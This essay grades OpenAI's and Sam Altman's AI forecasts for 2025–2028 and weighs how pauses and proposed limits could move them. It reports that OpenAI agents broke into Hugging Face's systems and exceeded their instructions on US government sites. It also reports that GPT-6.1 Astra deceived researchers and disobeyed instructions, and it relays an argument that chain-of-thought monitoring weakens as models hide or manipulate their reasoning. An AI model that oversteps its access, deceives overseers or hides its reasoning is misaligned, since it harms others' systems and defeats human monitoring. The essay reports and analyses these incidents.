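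Before releasing the material, OpenAI gave it to five outside physicists and mathematicians to review, including the Nobel laureate David Gross, who chaired the group, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory. Their main task was to check that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones, according to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They published the proof on 10 November, after what Lausson (2026) describes in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* as weeks of frustration among mathematicians.

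In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "initially a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. The proof settles only half of the Millennium problem, which also requires proving a "mass gap", a minimum energy for the theory's particles.

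The proof gives firmer support to a theory that physicists already trusted, but it yields no new predictions they could measure. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the three October results "discoveries" but describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which experts still have to turn into understanding. The fairest score is that the 2028 forecast came true early in mathematics and remains open in the experimental sciences, where confirming a result takes laboratory work and can't be done overnight by computer.

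### Predictions still open

The next deadline is 31 December 2026. Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system by then that he would call AGI, so only he can say whether the prediction came true.

Altman also wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that robots able to do "tasks in the real world" might arrive in 2027. Factory robots that weld cars fit that description decades ago. He presumably meant general-purpose robots that can handle unfamiliar places and varied jobs, but he gave no example that would settle what counts. Robots also have to be built and sold before they change anything, so this prediction is more like the one about agents and companies than the one about discoveries.

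Altman told Die Welt that discoveries people could not make alone would become very plausible in about September 2027. The Navier–Stokes proof is the best candidate so far, but Buckmaster and Alpöge were close behind or ahead on related problems, and they were using AI too. Nobody can now find out how long people would have needed without AI.

Altman predicted that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends on 20 January 2029. Whether that prediction is scored as correct will depend heavily on which of his tests for AGI he applies.

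### The superalignment deadline

OpenAI had already dropped one goal with a deadline. On 5 July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a project led by Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

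The project's first step was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which OpenAI would then run in large numbers. The March 2028 goal continues this one, since OpenAI's September 2026 description of the automated researcher also covers alignment. OpenAI kept the goal after the team ended, but the date moved back almost nine months, from July 2027 to March 2028. The real delay is longer, because under the 2023 plan OpenAI needed the automated researcher well before the deadline in order to use it.

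The episode shows that OpenAI can give up a dated goal for reasons unrelated to technical feasibility. The March 2028 goal is less likely to be dropped this way, because an automated researcher should improve the models OpenAI sells, whereas the Superalignment team competed with products for chips. Under financial pressure, OpenAI would find it easier to neglect the alignment half of the goal than the deep learning half.

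### How other forecasters did

Altman's mixed record looks better when compared with those of other forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

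The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

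Todd is grading a contest he took part in, and he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the conclusion that others' forecasts were too slow suits him. But he reports his own misses, including a revenue forecast that may prove too high, and the mathematics results are easy to verify.

His scores also depend on what people were predicting. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Altman's record also varies with the type of prediction. OpenAI greatly underestimated what its models could prove, while Altman overestimated how quickly agents would change what companies produce. His February 2026 forecast of early superintelligence is about what models can do, so the second kind of error is less relevant to it, except where superintelligence requires good judgement on work that nobody can check quickly.

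Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts, since what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. One way to apply this to OpenAI's longer forecasts is to multiply the time allowed by up to three. The automated researcher was due 29 months after the livestream, and tripling that would put it as late as January 2033. Tripling Altman's couple of years would put early superintelligence as late as February 2032.

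But the same evidence fits a fixed delay of up to a year, which would give March 2029 and February 2029. We can't tell which correction is right from Todd's 18 months of data, because few long-range forecasts came due in that time. The multiplier seems more natural if leaders overestimate the speed of progress, and the fixed delay if they underestimate how long it takes to finish a product and get people to use it.

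A comparison with *AI 2027* favours the multiplier. Its scenario predicts faster progress than OpenAI's dates imply. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 75%, a development the scenario puts 12 months away would take 16. The same correction to OpenAI's 29 months moves the automated researcher to about January 2029.

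### The case that the dates serve fundraising

OpenAI set its two research goals on 28 October 2025, the day it completed a restructuring that gave investors conventional shares. It had said in December 2024 that investors wanted such shares before providing as much capital as it needed. On the same livestream Altman described about $1.4 trillion of data-centre commitments, which OpenAI cannot pay for without outside money. Sceptics can reasonably point out that a forecast date two or three years away is well suited to raising it, because the date is close enough to justify investing now, but the company will have spent the money by the time anyone can check the forecast.

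The missed prediction about agents also helps their case. Altman published it in the same month that OpenAI launched Operator, its first agent for consumers, so the clearest failure on the scorecard is the prediction most closely tied to a product OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI was too cautious in its mathematics forecasts, which had much less to do with its products.

The shared date is weaker evidence than it seems. Pachocki and Chen had discussed an automated researcher on a podcast a month before the restructuring, so OpenAI did not invent the idea for the occasion. It may have chosen that day to add the dates because it expected a large audience. Altman also warned that day that OpenAI might "totally fail", which would be an odd thing to say if the only aim were to attract investors.

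In June 2026 OpenAI published its company plan on the day it confidentially filed for its first public share sale. Investors like ambitious plans, but US law makes a company liable for misleading statements in an offering, and the usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover a first public sale. The June wording was softer than the October version, which fits legal caution better than a wish to attract investors. Lawyers could have caused some of that softening, and if so, the June plan is weaker evidence that Altman and Pachocki had become less confident.

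The contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a different kind of incentive, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. Before the restructuring, OpenAI's board could decide when that had happened. Under the terms announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

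OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist. The panel made OpenAI's incentive harder to act on, because a generous definition from Altman would no longer be enough. The clause also explains little about the dates compared here, because it did not mention superintelligence or an automated researcher. Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI but took it back within days, even though the clause gave OpenAI a reason to stand by the claim.

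### What a motive can and cannot explain

A forecaster's interest in raising money is a reason to check a predicted date carefully, but it doesn't make the date wrong. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu describes a common response to criticism of AI sceptics, which is that everyone who says AI is real is a self-interested liar. Luu, who doesn't work at an AI company and has only a small stake in the industry, reviewed the record of Zitron, a widely cited sceptic. In November 2024 Zitron had called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. A sceptic's mistakes don't make Altman right, but they show that people with nothing to sell can also be wrong.

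If fundraising were driving the dates, most of OpenAI's wrong forecasts should be too early. Altman's 2025 date for AGI and the prediction about companies' output fit that pattern. The discovery forecasts do not, because progress was much faster than OpenAI predicted. These are only a few cases, and the discovery forecasts all rest on the same burst of progress in mathematics, so they should count as closer to one success than three. The discovery forecasts are still hard to explain if OpenAI always exaggerates in its forecasts.

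Optimistic forecasts also have causes other than commercial interest. The AI Futures Project has no AI models to sell, yet its scenario also predicted faster progress than has occurred. People who watch AI improve every day may expect the next step to come as easily as the last.

Self-interest probably affects how OpenAI declares success more than which dates it picks. The company graded itself on the research intern goal, and it could do the same for the automated researcher in 2028. For Yang–Mills, it let outsiders examine the proof first. They found that OpenAI's own test was too weak, and the proof then passed a harder one.

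## How pauses and proposed limits affect the dates

OpenAI can change when its own forecasts come true, since it builds the systems and may decide to build them more slowly. A date for superintelligence or an automated researcher is therefore partly a forecast of what OpenAI, its competitors and governments will choose to do. This makes it harder to score than a weather forecast, because forecasters can't change the weather.

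Altman qualified his New Delhi forecast with the words "on our current trajectory", so it applies only if nobody changes course. Suppose early superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by February 2028 if companies go at full speed, and there is a 40% chance that they slow down enough to miss the date. If the two were independent, the overall chance of it arriving by then would be 18%. But companies are most likely to slow down when progress is fast enough to frighten them. If the chance of a slowdown were 70% in the cases where superintelligence would otherwise arrive on time, the overall chance would be 9%.

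Nobody knows the real probabilities, but OpenAI's decisions since July 2026 give some idea of how much time a slowdown costs.

### What OpenAI stopped between July and September

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but continued other research. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI disclosed in its September progress report that most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements.

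On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cybersecurity capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and confined the model to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. GPUs allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

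These percentages are enough to calculate Astra's share of the GPUs. If Astra-class models started the week with 100 GPUs, they lost 59 and other models gained 50. That gain was 17.2%, so the other models started with about 290 GPUs, almost three times as many as Astra. Astra's share fell from about 25% to 11%, but the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it imposed the restrictions. Assuming the restrictions had the same effect throughout, OpenAI lost about half a day of research if the extra work on other models was just as useful, or about four days if that work was useless. Astra itself could have been delayed by as much as 16 days if its development slowed in proportion to its computing power. The restrictions did not keep the model from the public, even though OpenAI rated it a critical cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that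 rating, according to Kahn.

Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a second pause in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which would put its start at about 20 September. Condon's account suggests that OpenAI decided on the pause only on 25 September, in which case it lasted about six days. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, so for three weeks the public could not have known that the pause was over.

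OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November, so customers waited at most two months longer. Much of the research behind the cancelled model probably carried over.

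| Decision | What it affected | Most research time it could have cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause from 20 July | reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | 14 days |
| Restrictions from 7 August | Astra-class models | 4 days |
| Pause ending 1 October | training of the latest models | 11 days |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | one release | 2 months, if none of the work carried over |

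The losses come to about three months if the cancellation is included, and otherwise to at most 29 days, or about 3% of the time between the October 2025 livestream and the end of March 2028. The true figure is probably a few weeks, because researchers had other work to do during the pauses and OpenAI needed the new safeguards anyway. That is much less than the uncertainty in any of the forecasts.

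The cancellation may matter more for what it revealed about models working independently. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at handling tasks without human help, which is also the main ability an automated researcher needs. If models become less trustworthy as they become more independent, OpenAI will have to solve that problem to meet its goal. A date extrapolated from the length of tasks models can complete doesn't account for this.

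### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Pachocki wrote in his essay of 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until laboratories shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

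His argument is mainly about monitoring. Researchers have no good theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, so they have to watch what it does. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning during training, so that training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide bad intentions there.

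Pachocki thinks this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He therefore expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, more chips will not be enough to meet the dates, because OpenAI could be ready to train a more capable model but decide that it could not monitor the model well enough.

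Pachocki also made a case for training much smarter models quickly, and the best reason he saw was to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Kahn calls this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The cases for speed and for slowing down are compatible if OpenAI builds defences quickly and slows down everything else, but a general model that can secure a network can usually do AI research too. Pachocki did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

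He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but preferred to focus on RSI and automated alignment research, which it considered more urgent. He believed that working towards RSI was the only way to stay at the frontier, but he doubted that greatly accelerating AI research was right for the field as a whole.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* argues that Pachocki's case for a slowdown "arrived with the numbers against it", because OpenAI published its figures on agents' running time the same day and had launched Astra three days earlier. The figures show that OpenAI was not slowing down much, but they don't weaken Pachocki's argument, since rapid progress is what worried him.

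### From safety standards to a limit on superintelligence

In November OpenAI's leaders moved from asking for better safeguards to asking for a limit on capability. Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits, using a measure called perplexity as the common scale (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman supported limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

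Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

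Perplexity suits Pachocki's worry about monitoring, because models that predict text better can also do more without visible reasoning. It is less suitable for limiting automated research, because reinforcement learning, better tools and longer thinking can all make an agent more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Pachocki had said in October 2025 that he expected much of the progress towards the automated researcher to come from longer thinking. A laboratory could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much better automated researcher. The score also has no obvious conversion into "relative to people", because few people do text prediction as a job.

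According to Sanders, Altman said on The a16z Show in December that he was not very confident a company could "push the button on full RSI" without something going wrong for people, and he wanted limits on "how fast and how far" RSI could go. Stanciuc reports that Altman described himself as a natural accelerationist who had reached this conclusion with regret. He did not think the limit had to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter.

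In February, Altman said the world should prepare for early superintelligence within a couple of years. By December, he was proposing that laboratories should not go as fast as they could. He did not revise the date, but the limits he wants would change the trajectory he based it on.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Hours before OpenAI's post on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had caused the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which will now start in January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and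 to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

The six-week pause is longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined. It does not directly affect OpenAI's March 2028 goal, though it gives OpenAI slightly less reason to hurry. It is also relevant to Altman's forecast, which covers superintelligence from any company.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei acknowledged that he had previously called for 60 days (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The difference matters most for a rapid takeoff. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to train each generation of models and cannot start the next until the waiting period ends. In the nine months between OpenAI's deadline and the end of 2028, it could complete 3 generations with no wait, 2.6 with a 14-day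 wait and 1.8 with a 60-day wait.

In practice, the laboratory would keep working with its older models, so the delay would be smaller. But if AI shortened each generation to two weeks, a 14-day wait would halve the pace. A fixed waiting period therefore slows progress only a little at today's speed, but much more in an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the March 2028 goal can survive a slowdown

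OpenAI has kept its deadline throughout. In a post on 6 September, it reported strong progress towards an automated researcher and admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed building the automated researcher as the first of the company's three main goals.

These positions are consistent if OpenAI can build an automated researcher and stop well short of full RSI. OpenAI argues that automated research being useful does not make rapid RSI desirable. The proposed limits fit this plan because they concern AI far more capable than people, which would not include a system that does research as well as a competent scientist. The limits would then delay superintelligence without delaying the research goal. For example, if three years of ordinary progress separate the research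 goal from superintelligence, limiting research to twice its old speed instead of four times would move superintelligence from December 2028 to September 2029.

This separation disappears if Altman's "early version" of superintelligence is more or less the automated researcher. A limit set far above human ability would then delay neither date, while a stricter one would delay both.

There is also good reason to think the research goal would slip by itself. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An agent that works for months on its own is harder to monitor than one that reports back every few hours, so the research goal could reach the first threshold before superintelligence does. OpenAI's pauses also affected reinforcement learning, which teaches agents to complete long tasks, and the company expects to have to "hit pause"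 again.

The two pauses took up about 25 of the 140 days between 20 July and 7 December, or 18%. If OpenAI kept pausing at the same rate until the deadline and made no progress during the pauses, the remaining 480 days of work would take 585 days. OpenAI would then have its automated researcher in mid-July 2028 instead of at the end of March. This estimate is pessimistic about short pauses, but it doesn't account for a long one.

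Which date slips depends on the version of the goal. OpenAI could probably meet the softer June and September 2026 versions even under strict limits, by keeping agents on short tasks and checking them often. But safety limits would restrict the autonomy that the October 2025 version requires.

A slowdown would also make a missed deadline harder to interpret. OpenAI could say it had held the system back for safety, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether this was true or OpenAI had failed to build it. The explanation would be more credible if OpenAI had announced the restriction beforehand and published its effects, as it did for Astra in September.

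### Whether the calls commit anyone to anything

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls OpenAI's two principles a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Landymore mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if somebody else were in charge of OpenAI. Both have a point, because a limit that can rise over time restricts nobody until someone sets a specific level. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that didn't.

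OpenAI responds that a laboratory that slows down alone will fall behind less cautious ones. The company says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is a reasonable argument for shared rules, but it also lets every company postpone restraint until the others agree.

OpenAI could do more without waiting for them. It has published its models' perplexity scores, so it could name the score at which it would stop. Altman also told Fortune in September that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI could apply that rule unilaterally, and the safety case would be much more convincing if outsiders judged it.

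The companies have given up something, and the critics go too far if they mean otherwise. OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to sell, and Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors would be watching its growth closely. But these sacrifices delayed the companies by only weeks, or a couple of months at most, and OpenAI acted only after its models had misbehaved.

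Binding rules could cause longer delays. Amodei has been more specific than Altman about what the rules should contain. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", and a power to block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Altman's position on enforcement is less clear. Stanciuc reports that Altman wants laboratories to agree on limits, but Sanders reports that Altman wants governments to impose them.

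President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Unless that policy changes, forecasts for 2028 should allow mainly for the delays that companies choose themselves, which have so far been short. A serious accident could change the policy quickly, and a forecaster who expects very fast progress should also expect more accidents.
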